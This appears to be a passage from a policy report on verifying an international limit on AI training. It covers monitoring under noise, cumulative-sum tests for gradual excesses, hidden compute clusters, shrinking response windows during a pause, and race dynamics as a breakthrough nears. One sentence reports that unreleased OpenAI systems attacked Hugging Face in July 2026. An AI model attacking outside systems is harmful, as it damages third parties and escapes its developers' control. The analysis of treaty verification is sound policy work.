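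### Laboratory games with better and worse monitoring

Rojas's *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports an experiment at the University of Massachusetts in which 288 students played 33 rounds in fixed pairs. They knew that they would play at least 30 rounds and that the game would then end at random. In each round, both players chose a low or high output. Demand was normal in 60% of rounds, high in 20% and low in 20%. In a normal round, each player earned 7.5 if both chose low output and 3.5 if both chose high. If only one chose high output, that player earned 12.5 and the other earned 2.1. A second set of payoffs made restraint more attractive, with each player earning 9.0 if both chose low output in a normal round.

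Some pairs never learned what demand had been. If a player in one of these pairs chose low output and earned 2.1, they could not tell whether demand had fallen or their partner had overproduced. The table shows how often both players chose low output.

| What the players learned | First payoffs | Second payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Demand in advance, and the partner's choice afterwards | 51% | 71% |
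| Only the partner's choice afterwards | 59% | 71% |
| Neither | 31% | 41% |

Hiding the partner's choice reduced joint restraint by about 30 percentage points. Learning demand in advance didn't increase restraint, and with the first set of payoffs it reduced it, because players then knew when cheating would earn them the most. Both players held back in 42% of high-demand rounds, compared with 58% of low-demand ones. This supports the earlier advice that monitors should reveal little about a rival's research progress.

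The results fit the formulas for false alarms only roughly. If both players hold back, the suspicious price appears whenever demand slumps, which happens in 20% of rounds. If one overproduces, that price or a lower one appears in 80% of rounds, so the likelihood ratio is 4. With a discount factor of 0.75, even a permanent price war can't deter cheating under the first payoffs, while a three-round price war can under the second. Yet both players held back 31% of the time under the first payoffs. They may have disliked risk, and Rojas calculates that sufficiently risk-averse players could sustain restraint under either set of payoffs.

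Permanent price wars described the students' choices better than temporary ones. But the best-fitting trigger was a price so low that it could occur only if at least one player had overproduced, so the students seem to have reacted more to proof of cheating than to false alarms. They could also send each other only one message, chosen from a fixed menu, before the first round. If cooperation broke down, a pair had no way to agree on when to resume it, whereas a treaty could provide one.

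Rojas also describes a 2009 experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette in which players saw a shared signal with varying amounts of noise. Players earned less as the noise increased. Most followed a simple rule based only on the latest signal, so they could resume cooperation as soon as it improved, unlike firms in a permanent price war. Together, the two experiments do not settle how long punishments naturally last.

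Aoyagi, Fréchette and V. Bhaskar compared perfect, public and private monitoring in the same underlying game in 2019. Players sustained cooperation in every version. When the evidence was noisy, they became more lenient and followed more complicated strategies, which limited the damage to cooperation. Wolitzky's example, in which states ignore their private alarms, is therefore too pessimistic about how people behave, perhaps because students playing strangers are never certain that a partner has complied.

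### How much of this applies to AI

Parties restrain themselves more when they can see what the others did, and this is the finding that transfers most safely to AI development. Both theory and experiments support it, and it doesn't depend on what the parties are competing over. But the size of the effect in the laboratory, a drop of 30 percentage points among students playing for about $30 each, is no guide to what two governments would do.

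The railways' experience also suggests that outside events will cause false alarms under an AI agreement. When the cause is public, such as a worldwide surge in chip orders, the states should correct for it before treating a reading as a breach. Revising the limit as training methods improve may be harder still, since cartels often failed to agree on new terms in industries that changed far more slowly than AI.

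Compensation suits small, measured excesses at declared sites, where an automatic cut in the next quarter's allowance could serve the same purpose as the lysine purchases. States can also write down the rules, employ inspectors openly and publish the results, which the lysine producers could not do because their cartel was illegal. But states would have to be stricter about hidden amounts. The lysine cartel survived the concealment of 5% of one member's quota, whereas the same share of a very large AI site could be enough for a forbidden training run, as in the earlier accounting example.

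The cartels give little reason to expect states to return to an AI limit after a long suspension. The railways went back to colluding after their price wars because they still had grain to carry at much the same cost. But after a suspension, each state would keep the models it had trained in the meantime.

Compensation also depends on what a member would lose by refusing to pay. A lysine producer that refused to buy back its excess would have put years of cartel profits at risk, and its rivals would still have been in business to compete with it. A state that expects a secret project to win the contest outright has much less to lose by refusing, so the agreement depends on other members detecting the project early enough to respond.

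## Guarding against hidden gains that add up and cannot be undone

Unlike a railway's secret rate cut, a secret training run gives a state a lasting gain. The state keeps the model and what its researchers have learned, and it can use the same chips for another run. A rival that responds can limit further gains but can't take back those already made.

The repeated-game results so far assumed that every period starts from the same payoff table. A breach with lasting effects changes that table, and Gan's formulas can be used to estimate the change. Suppose B's secret training run permanently raises its expected share of strategic control from 50% to 60%. B then gets 1.24 a period instead of 1.0 while both states race during the suspension, and 2.86 instead of 2.5 once they return to the limit, so it keeps its gain after the punishment ends. With perfect monitoring and a discount factor of 0.9,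 a one-period suspension deters a breach that has no lasting effect. If the breach moves the split to 60:40, the suspension has to last three periods, and at 75:25 it has to last eight.

An agreement could avoid such long suspensions by letting the injured state train a model as capable as the violator's before the limit resumes. That would make the split more even again, but both states would have more dangerous models, and the violator might not reveal everything it had learned.

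Aarne and Petrie model the extreme case, in which breaking the agreement starts a race with one winner. They set the value of a kept agreement at 1 and the value of losing, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Defecting first pays if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to defect wins > 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, which Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable, defecting is worthwhile only if the defector's chance of winning exceeds 74%. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough. They think a defector whose rival notices quickly might have little better than an even chance of winning, while one that builds a large lead first could have a much better chance.

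### What a hidden cluster could train

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is roughly at the limit of what satellites can detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that one could be concealed. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations a year. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

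| Run to match | 10,000 chips, today's methods | 10,000 chips, methods improving tenfold a year | 100,000 chips, today's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 months | 2 months | 6 days |
| Grok 4 | 4 years | 17 months | 5 months |
| A run five times the size of Grok 4's | 20 years | 25 months | 2 years |

The figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it. The third column uses IFP's suggested rate of improvement and assumes that, where waiting saves time, the violator waits for better methods and then starts a run of about five months. The last row matters because developers may already have made larger runs than Grok 4's without disclosing their size, given Epoch AI's finding that frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

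The figure for Grok 4 is uncertain. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which 10,000 chips could supply in 2.8 years instead of four. Both estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI says are often vague.

A single cluster just small enough to escape detection can't quickly match the frontier with today's training methods. It becomes a serious threat if the agreement freezes the legal frontier for several years while training methods keep improving. A hidden cluster ten times larger would be a threat within months.

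### Tests that add up small excesses

A state can also gain secretly by running a declared site slightly over the cap, month after month. In the earlier example of monthly readings with a 10% error, a 10% excess usually stayed below the alarm line. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for this kind of problem in quality control. Inspectors keep a running total, called a cumulative sum, and each month they add the measured excess minus a fixed allowance. They reset the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raise an alarm if it passes a set line.

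Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the allowance should be half the excess that the inspectors most want to catch. To catch an excess of 10%, they would subtract 5 points a month. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) gives the alarm line that produces one false alarm in 370 readings on average. In this example, the line is a total of 41 points, and monthly readings would produce one false alarm about every 31 years on average.

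Suppose a state's monthly readings are 12, 4, 15, 9, 16, 7 and 14% above the limit. None reaches the 16.5% line from the earlier example. But the running total after each month is 7, 6, 16, 20, 31, 33 and 42, so the alarm sounds in the seventh month.

The next table compares this test with one that raises an alarm whenever a single reading is more than 28% above the limit. The two tests produce false alarms equally rarely. Total gain is given in months of the state's allowance.

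| Constant excess | Average wait, single reading | Total gain by then | Average wait, cumulative sum | Total gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 months | 4.4 | 28 months | 1.4 |
| 10% | 27 months | 2.7 | 8.5 months | 0.9 |
| 20% | 4.6 months | 0.9 | 3.4 months | 0.7 |
| 30% | 1.7 months | 0.5 | 2.2 months | 0.7 |

*A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses a formula by the statistician David Siegmund that closely estimates the waits under the cumulative test. When gains add up, the total matters more than the monthly excess. However small a constant excess the state chooses, it can expect to gain only a little over two months' allowance before the cumulative test catches it. Under the single-reading test, it could gain more than four and a half months' allowance.

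*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports a similar difference in escalator maintenance records. A cumulative test set to allow about one false alarm in 3,000 would have raised an alarm by the 16th observation, while the single-reading test missed the change even when set to allow one in 50.

Resetting the total at zero also stops a state from using years of good behaviour to offset a later breach, as it could if inspectors averaged the whole record. But the single-reading test detects the largest excess in the table faster, so an agreement should use both tests. The IAEA similarly distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount of nuclear material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over many months.

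Some protracted diversions are too small for any such test. At the large plutonium plant described earlier, a thief who took 8 kilograms over a year would remove about 0.67 kilograms a month, while each monthly measurement would have an error of 6.7 kilograms. Even a cumulative test tuned to that loss would take more than ten years on average to detect it. Constant bias also adds up, just as cheating does. If a meter read 5% too high, an honest state using its full allowance would set off the alarm about every 28 months instead of every 31 years. Cumulative tests also cannot detect a cluster that has no meter.

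### How long a rival has to respond

Evidence of a secret advance is useful only if it comes while the other state can still respond. Gan works out how long the other state has, and how that time changes during a pause.

The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Computing power doubles every six months in both countries, but research capacity doubles only once a year because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or adopting methods the leader developed. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

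If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it closes the gap. With constant research speed a, diffusion rate b and initial gap G, it catches up after

ln(1 + bG / a) / b months.

Gan's fuller version lets research speed up over time. Gan sets its inputs so that the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lead, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's judgment.

Both countries then agree to pause for 36 months. A breakout is a secret advance past the agreed limit, meant to win a lead before the rival can respond. The response window is the time from the start of a breakout until it is too late to respond. Gan calculates the window for a breakout by the follower as the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme, which is zero in the main example. For a breakout by the leader, Gan assumes a window of 12 months.

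The two countries choose how much to spend on monitoring. If monitoring would produce m findings a month during a breakout, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A state caught in time gets the racing payoff of 1.0, and one that escapes gets 3.2. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Cooperation then has to meet two conditions:

- To deter a breakout, m must be at least 0.383 / w. The 0.383 is Gan's breakout temptation, the logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5.
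- To keep both countries willing to take part, monitoring must cost no more than the gain from restraint, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556.

With a 12-month window, deterrence requires an average of 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months. The chance of a finding within those 12 months is then 32%, which, as shown earlier, is just enough to deter a breakout.

But a state that tried a breakout anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take 0.192 findings a month, more than three times what the countries would pay for. Even if they spent all the gain from restraint on monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time. Governments that fear a single success more than Gan's payoffs imply would find this level of monitoring inadequate.

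### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, neither country's best model improves, but both countries keep adding chips. A country that breaks out later therefore has more computing power and covers the same gap in less time.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs | Highest tolerable chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 | 43% |
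| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 | 33% |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 | 20% |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 | 3% |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 | none |

Gan's two conditions can both hold only while the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383 / 0.0556). The window falls below that at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than restraint is worth, and both countries would rather race.

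In Gan's model, every finding is true. The last column adds a chance that a false finding ends the pause and starts a race, and assumes that this chance is the same whether or not anyone cheats. Such errors don't change the amount of monitoring needed for deterrence, but they reduce what the countries gain from cooperating. By month 18, a 3% chance of a false alarm would be enough to make the agreement not worth joining, though at the start it would be worth joining even with a much higher chance.

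The closing date moves a long way when Gan changes other inputs.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in an open race | 2.9 |
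| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
| Equal rivals, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never possible |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

A follower that has the leader's compute but is still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At half the monitoring cost, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least begin. If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the violator ahead immediately. Cooperation then depends on how large a lead has to be before it is decisive, which nobody knows.

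The closing date also depends on how fast compute is assumed to grow. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's stock of compute at about 2.2-fold a year. With these slower rates and a 12-month decisive lead, Gan's formula for equal rivals gives a closing date between months 17 and 20, rather than month 12.4.

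### When the leader would rather not race

The deterrent also fails if the leader would not restart after discovering a breakout. In Gan's main example, an open race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but the same paper's simulation of AI development puts the risk at 80% if a race begins at the start of the pause. With a 20% chance of avoiding catastrophe and strategic control valued at 2, restarting would give the leader an expected benefit of 0.4, while the extra development costs alone would be 0.6. The leader would do better to keep waiting, and the follower would know this.

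Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. The threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, but by month 10.4 the response window is too short. Under these assumptions, an agreement could deter cheating for only about four months. If AI development is much less dangerous, with a 25% risk at full speed without a rival, the threat is credible from the start. But restraint is then worth so little that the countries would stop paying for the necessary monitoring almost at once, at month 0.1.

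Gan's dates should not be used to set the length of a treaty, because the model uses illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs, covers a single round of decisions, and treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In the simulation, a follower that broke out at the start of the pause would overtake the leader's frozen model, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, since it holds in every variant that starts with a window, as long as compute keeps growing during the pause.

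### Seventeen years of secret weapons work

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a breach can continue. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but provides for no inspectors. Within about two years, Moscow had created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that used vaccine and drug research as cover for weapons work. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

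In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States publicly raised the possibility of a treaty violation in 1980, but Western scientists disagreed for years about the Soviet explanation. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British and American governments then confronted Gorbachev in private. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end.

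About 15 years passed before an insider of that rank came forward. If findings came that rarely on average, Gan's deterrence condition would require a response window of nearly six years. One case can't establish a rate, and an AI agreement with meters and inspectors should detect violations more often. Still, the programme's size did not reveal it, and the most visible evidence had an innocent explanation that many experts found plausible.

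Biological weapons gave Moscow no decisive advantage, so the delay did not make the West lose the Cold War. The knowledge gained in the programme remained after it ended. In the 1990s, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly to keep them from selling their skills elsewhere.

### Making the window longer

Hidden chips are easiest to limit before the agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, a secret cluster can use only chips that were already hidden when the states joined. This would also slow Gan's clock, because a secret programme with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't benefit from the growth of its country's declared clusters, though it would still benefit from better training methods.

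Tracking should therefore begin well before the limit takes effect. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of everything sold to date was sold in the last 12 months, so a year of tracking before the agreement began would cover most of the stock. The states could also allow a short period for declaring forgotten or concealed chips without penalty, since a state that feared punishment for declaring chips late would have a reason to keep them hidden.

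A faster response also helps. In Gan's example, each month of delay in restarting brings the closing date forward by about four months. The reserve cluster suggested earlier would let an injured state respond almost at once. However, Aarne and Petrie warn that verification alone leaves all parties with large amounts of computing power they could switch to forbidden work, so if an agreement collapsed, an extremely rapid and dangerous race could start. Chips that enforce the limit themselves would reduce that danger. But if one state found a way around the controls, its rivals would still be bound by them, and its lead could grow quickly.

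In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement by a year, which is more than removing a month or two of delay does. Cheaper meters would help, but the model's costs don't include the exposure of secrets that Coe and Vaynman describe, so governments may refuse monitoring that looks affordable in the model.

Verified safety research would make restraint worth more. Gan estimates that cooperation could last until month 25.5 if the follower matched the leader's safety research during the pause. The countries could afford to verify this research as long as doing so raised the cost of monitoring by no more than about 27%.

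Shorter terms are a less dependable remedy. If the pause ends before a secret programme can catch up, the leader restarts on schedule and keeps its lead even if it has detected nothing. A six-month term would be short enough at the start of Gan's example but not at month 24, when catching up takes 5.74 months. Renewing the pause also gives a secret programme more time, so each review needs a thorough inspection, not just a vote to continue.

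The review should also shorten the deadline for detecting a breach. Detecting a breakout after ten months would be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began at month 12, when the follower could catch up in 8.61 months.

Limiting the growth of computing power would directly address the cause of the shrinking response window. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production. If compute stopped growing altogether, the window in Gan's model would stay the same length throughout the pause. This would have a major drawback, because the same chips run AI services for hospitals, companies and the public. Better training methods could also still shorten the window.

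## Holding restraint together when a breakthrough looks near

A state's threat to answer a breach may no longer deter its rival, even if the state has enough time to respond. Suppose laboratories in both countries seem close to an AI system that could do most AI research by itself, and each government believes that whoever gets it first will win the contest. A secret advance is then more valuable because a small lead could soon become decisive, and the threat of punishment carries less weight because the contest may be over before the punishment comes.

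### How much an agreement can withstand

The earlier example had a false-alarm probability of 5%, a detection probability of 32%, a discount factor of 0.9 and Gan's payoffs. The harshest joint punishment is to suspend the limit for good, which costs each state the whole value of the agreement. A breach therefore stays unprofitable only while

g ≤ δ(q − p) × v / (1 − δ),

where g is the temptation and v is the value of restraint per period after the loss from false alarms. With these numbers, the agreement survives a rise in temptation from 0.7 to about 2.5, but the suspensions get much longer. They have to last 2.2 periods at 0.7, about six at 1.4, twelve at 2.0 and 46 at 2.5.

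To model a shorter future, suppose the contest has a chance h of ending in each period, after which neither state gains anything from restraint. Each state then weights the next period's payoff by δ(1 − h) instead of δ. With the temptation still at 0.7, restraint fails once h passes about 27%. The table treats each period as a quarter of a year.

| Chance that the contest ends, per quarter | The same, per year | Largest temptation that can be deterred | Quarters of suspension needed at a temptation of 0.7 |
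|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.51 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 19% | 1.84 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 1.42 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 59% | 0.92 | 4.1 |
| 25% | 68% | 0.76 | 6.2 |

A near breakthrough would probably bring both changes at once. If it doubled the temptation to 1.4, restraint would fail once the chance per quarter reached 10%, instead of 27%. But restraint would last longer than the table suggests if the states still had something to gain from each other's cooperation after the contest.

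### A last period that both sides can see

If both governments knew the date of the breakthrough, restraint could fail long before it, through the same backward induction as in the earlier 20-period game. An uncertain date blocks the first step of that reasoning, because any period might be followed by another in which the rival can respond. Deterrence instead weakens gradually as the breakthrough becomes more likely.

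Pedro Dal Bó tested this difference in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). Some players faced prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random, while others played a fixed number of rounds equal to the average length of the random games. Players cooperated more when the end was uncertain.

Cooperation can last for a while even when players know which round will be the last. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel combined earlier experiments with a new one. Players learned to cooperate until a certain round and then defect, and with experience they defected earlier. Governments would face an AI breakthrough only once, so they could not learn from repeated endings, but their planners could work out the reasons for defecting early in advance.

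### Booms, recessions and shifting power

Cartel members are similarly more tempted to cheat when demand is high. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) explain in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* that the punishment for cheating does not rise with the temptation, because the punishment depends on average future demand.

Rotemberg and Saloner's 1984 working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, includes a model of price competition in which a firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market. Suppose two colluding firms could each earn 1 in a slump and 3 in a boom, slumps and booms are equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.55. Cheating in a boom would gain a firm another 3, while a permanent price war would cost it only about 2.4. To keep the cartel together, the firms therefore have to settle for a boom profit of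 about 1.6 each, which reduces the gain from cheating.

The evidence for this is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner cited railways, cars and cement in support, but Ellison's later study of the railways found some evidence for Green and Porter's explanation. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. However, prices in high-margin industries tended to move against the business cycle, as Rotemberg and Saloner predict.

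Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let firms' expectations of future demand depend on current demand. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, because they would lose little future profit in a price war. When a breakthrough looks near, developers have much to gain from cheating, as firms do in a boom, and little to lose if restraint ends, as firms do in a recession.

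A breakthrough may also change the balance of power between the states. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argued that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war that both sides would prefer to avoid. Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 per period, or 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, and a fight would destroy a fifth of it. State A has a 60% chance of winning a fight today, but only a 20% chance next period.

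If A fights now, it expects 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. If it waits, B can offer it the whole prize for this period, but from then on B has no reason to give A more than the 1.6 A could expect from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 2.44, so A fights. B would promise more, but A can't rely on B to keep the promise once B is stronger. A state that expects its rival to pull far ahead in AI has the same reason to break out, or to attack the rival's data centres, while it still can.

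### What players do when they fall behind

A recent experiment gives limited support to the idea that the state that is behind is more dangerous than the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed 338 online participants who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player advanced one step by choosing Safe development or 1.5 steps by choosing Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front won a large prize but could lose everything in a setback, which became more likely the more often that player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

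Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one of the two full models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, a larger lead instead went with slightly more Unsafe choices.

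The rival's last move was a much stronger predictor. A player who was level in the race and had chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players also had little reason to hold back together, since each earned 2 per round when both chose Unsafe and only 1 when both chose Safe. The results are therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour than that falling behind would break a valuable agreement.

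### When the danger is shared

A near breakthrough can also strengthen restraint if it might destroy both states. Suppose, in Gan's formulas, that the chance of catastrophe rises to 35% if one country advances alone and 50% if both do, with everything else unchanged. If its rival keeps the limit, a state gets a payoff of 2.45 from racing and 2.5 from keeping the limit too. If its rival races, it gets 0.7 from racing and 0.45 from waiting. Each state therefore wants to do whatever the other does. This agreement can survive even a known last period, because both would keep the limit in that period if each expected the other to, and the threat to race then instead gives them a reason to comply earlier.

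Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider the harm from catastrophe large enough compared with the benefit of winning, both pause. If they consider it somewhat smaller, each may pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the follower races. When the states are nearly level and give the danger little weight, the only stable outcome is a race. Greater certainty that superintelligence can be built also encourages racing, so signs of a breakthrough could weaken restraint unless they also make the danger look greater. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.

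Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, give a fuller account of when shared danger is enough to sustain restraint. They model two profit-maximising firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

1. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from zero to a maximum speed, and can pause or resume at any time.
2. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate, β.
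3. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed fraction s of the maximum speed.
4. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits for good, and the risk is at least as high the further ahead that firm is. A pause doesn't remove the risk until safety catches up.

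Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race at full speed. In the other, which they call pacing, firms that are level advance together with the safety threshold. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to slow down and let it catch up. If firms start too far above the threshold, they race even under the pacing rule.

Which pattern survives depends on the effective disaster rate. This is the constant rate at which a race from the threshold would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing risk.

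- Below (1 − s)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. When both firms race, their profits grow faster by this amount than under pacing, which more than makes up for the danger.
- Between that rate and (1 − s)α, both patterns are equilibria. The firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone, because a rival that keeps racing still pushes the frontier into danger.
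- Above (1 − s)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

In one of the paper's examples, rescaled to years, a firm's profit grows by 20% a year from its own full-speed development and shrinks by 10% a year from its rival's. The firm discounts the future at 30% a year, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. The two cutoffs are then disaster rates of 5% and 10% a year. At a disaster rate of 9%, pacing is worth 4.0 times a firm's current annual profit and racing is worth 3.4 times, but the firms could still end up racing.

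Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on the whole history of play. If the disaster rate never exceeds the upper cutoff and both firms prefer pacing to racing, the threat of an endless race can support permanent pacing.

### Progress that rivals see late

Those results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In another version, each firm keeps its models internal for a fixed time before deploying them, and the rival can see them only after deployment. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead during that time and keeps it after the rival responds. The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the same example, with a disaster rate that is constant above the safety threshold.

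| Disaster rate above the threshold | Equilibria if progress is visible at once | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | Racing only | None |
| 6% | Racing and pacing | 0.9 years |
| 7% | Racing and pacing | 2.0 years |
| 8% | Racing and pacing | 3.5 years |
| 9% | Racing and pacing | 6.1 years |
| 12% | Pacing only | Any |

With any lag, racing also remains a possible outcome, even at 12%. The figures depend on invented growth rates, so a government can't use them to work out how long a delay it could accept. The model also assumes that internal systems are harmless until deployment, but the OpenAI systems that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been released. If hidden systems are dangerous, secret racing is less attractive to a developer that recognises the danger.

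*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, examines how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped. It assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that all the danger comes from pushing the frontier further. If each firm sees the other stop immediately, both stop by the point where the profit from continuing alone no longer justifies the added risk. Backward induction favours restraint here, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and then want to stop too.

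If firms take long enough to notice that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster becomes one possible equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would lose too much ground in the meantime. A shorter delay rules this out, and the firms then go past the stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

Faster news about a rival can backfire when trust is very low. A firm that doubts its rival will ever stop may prefer to continue until it has proof, and quick detection means it loses little by waiting. A plan to stop on a common date can then collapse. In the paper's worked example, this happens only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at roughly 7% to 12%, and even faster detection makes stopping worthwhile again. These narrow conditions make the effect a weak argument against better monitoring. A bigger limitation is that real AI pauses are reversible.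 Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could support either an earlier stop or a longer race.

### How near governments may think it is

The effect of a near breakthrough on restraint depends on how close governments believe it is. They have little independent evidence, because developers mostly decide what to disclose about how far AI systems automate AI research. A government might therefore learn about its own laboratories' progress long before it learns about its rival's.

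Public statements suggest that some people take the prospect seriously. Roussel and colleagues cite Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival American companies supported him. These statements don't show what the American and Chinese governments privately expect.

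The table at the start of this section shows how much those expectations matter. In Gan's simulation, the leader reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in month 39.6. A government that expected the contest to last about that long, with the same chance of ending in every quarter, would put that chance at 8%, and the agreement could still deter a temptation of about 1.6. A government that expected the contest to last nine months would put the chance at 33%, and no joint suspension would deter that government. Restraint fails even if only one of the two governments thinks the end is near.

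Beliefs about danger vary just as much. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Trump called the technology "almost completely good", which suggests he gives the danger much less weight.

### Acting before the last stretch

A tighter cap can delay the breakthrough, but the states have to adopt it early. Suppose the current cap leaves a 30% chance per quarter that the contest ends, which is too high for restraint to survive. If a tighter cap reduced that chance to 10%, the agreement could withstand a temptation of up to 1.42, so it would hold even if the tighter cap raised the temptation from 0.7 to 1.0. Once the states are past the point where restraint fails, neither has a reason to keep a promise to tighten the cap.

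In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, a cartel relaxes its restraint when the temptation to cheat is high. That could work for a temporary temptation, such as one side receiving a large shipment of chips, but when a breakthrough is near, a looser cap would bring it closer.

Better inspection keeps helping as a breakthrough becomes more likely. With false alarms still at 5% and a temptation of 0.7, the states could sustain restraint at a 30% chance of a breakthrough per quarter by raising the detection probability from 32% to 35%. They would need to detect about 47% of breaches if the chance were 40%, and about 64% if it were 50%. If the chance were above about 63%, even certain detection would not be enough. Inspections should become more frequent as laboratories approach agreed milestones, but their dates should stay unpredictable, because a known last inspection would create another last period.

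Inspectors would also need to see internal models, not just released ones. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. If rival governments used such evaluators, the evaluators would have access to some of the most valuable secrets in the contest. They should therefore report whether a developer has crossed a milestone but not how close it is, since a report that a rival is close could start the race.

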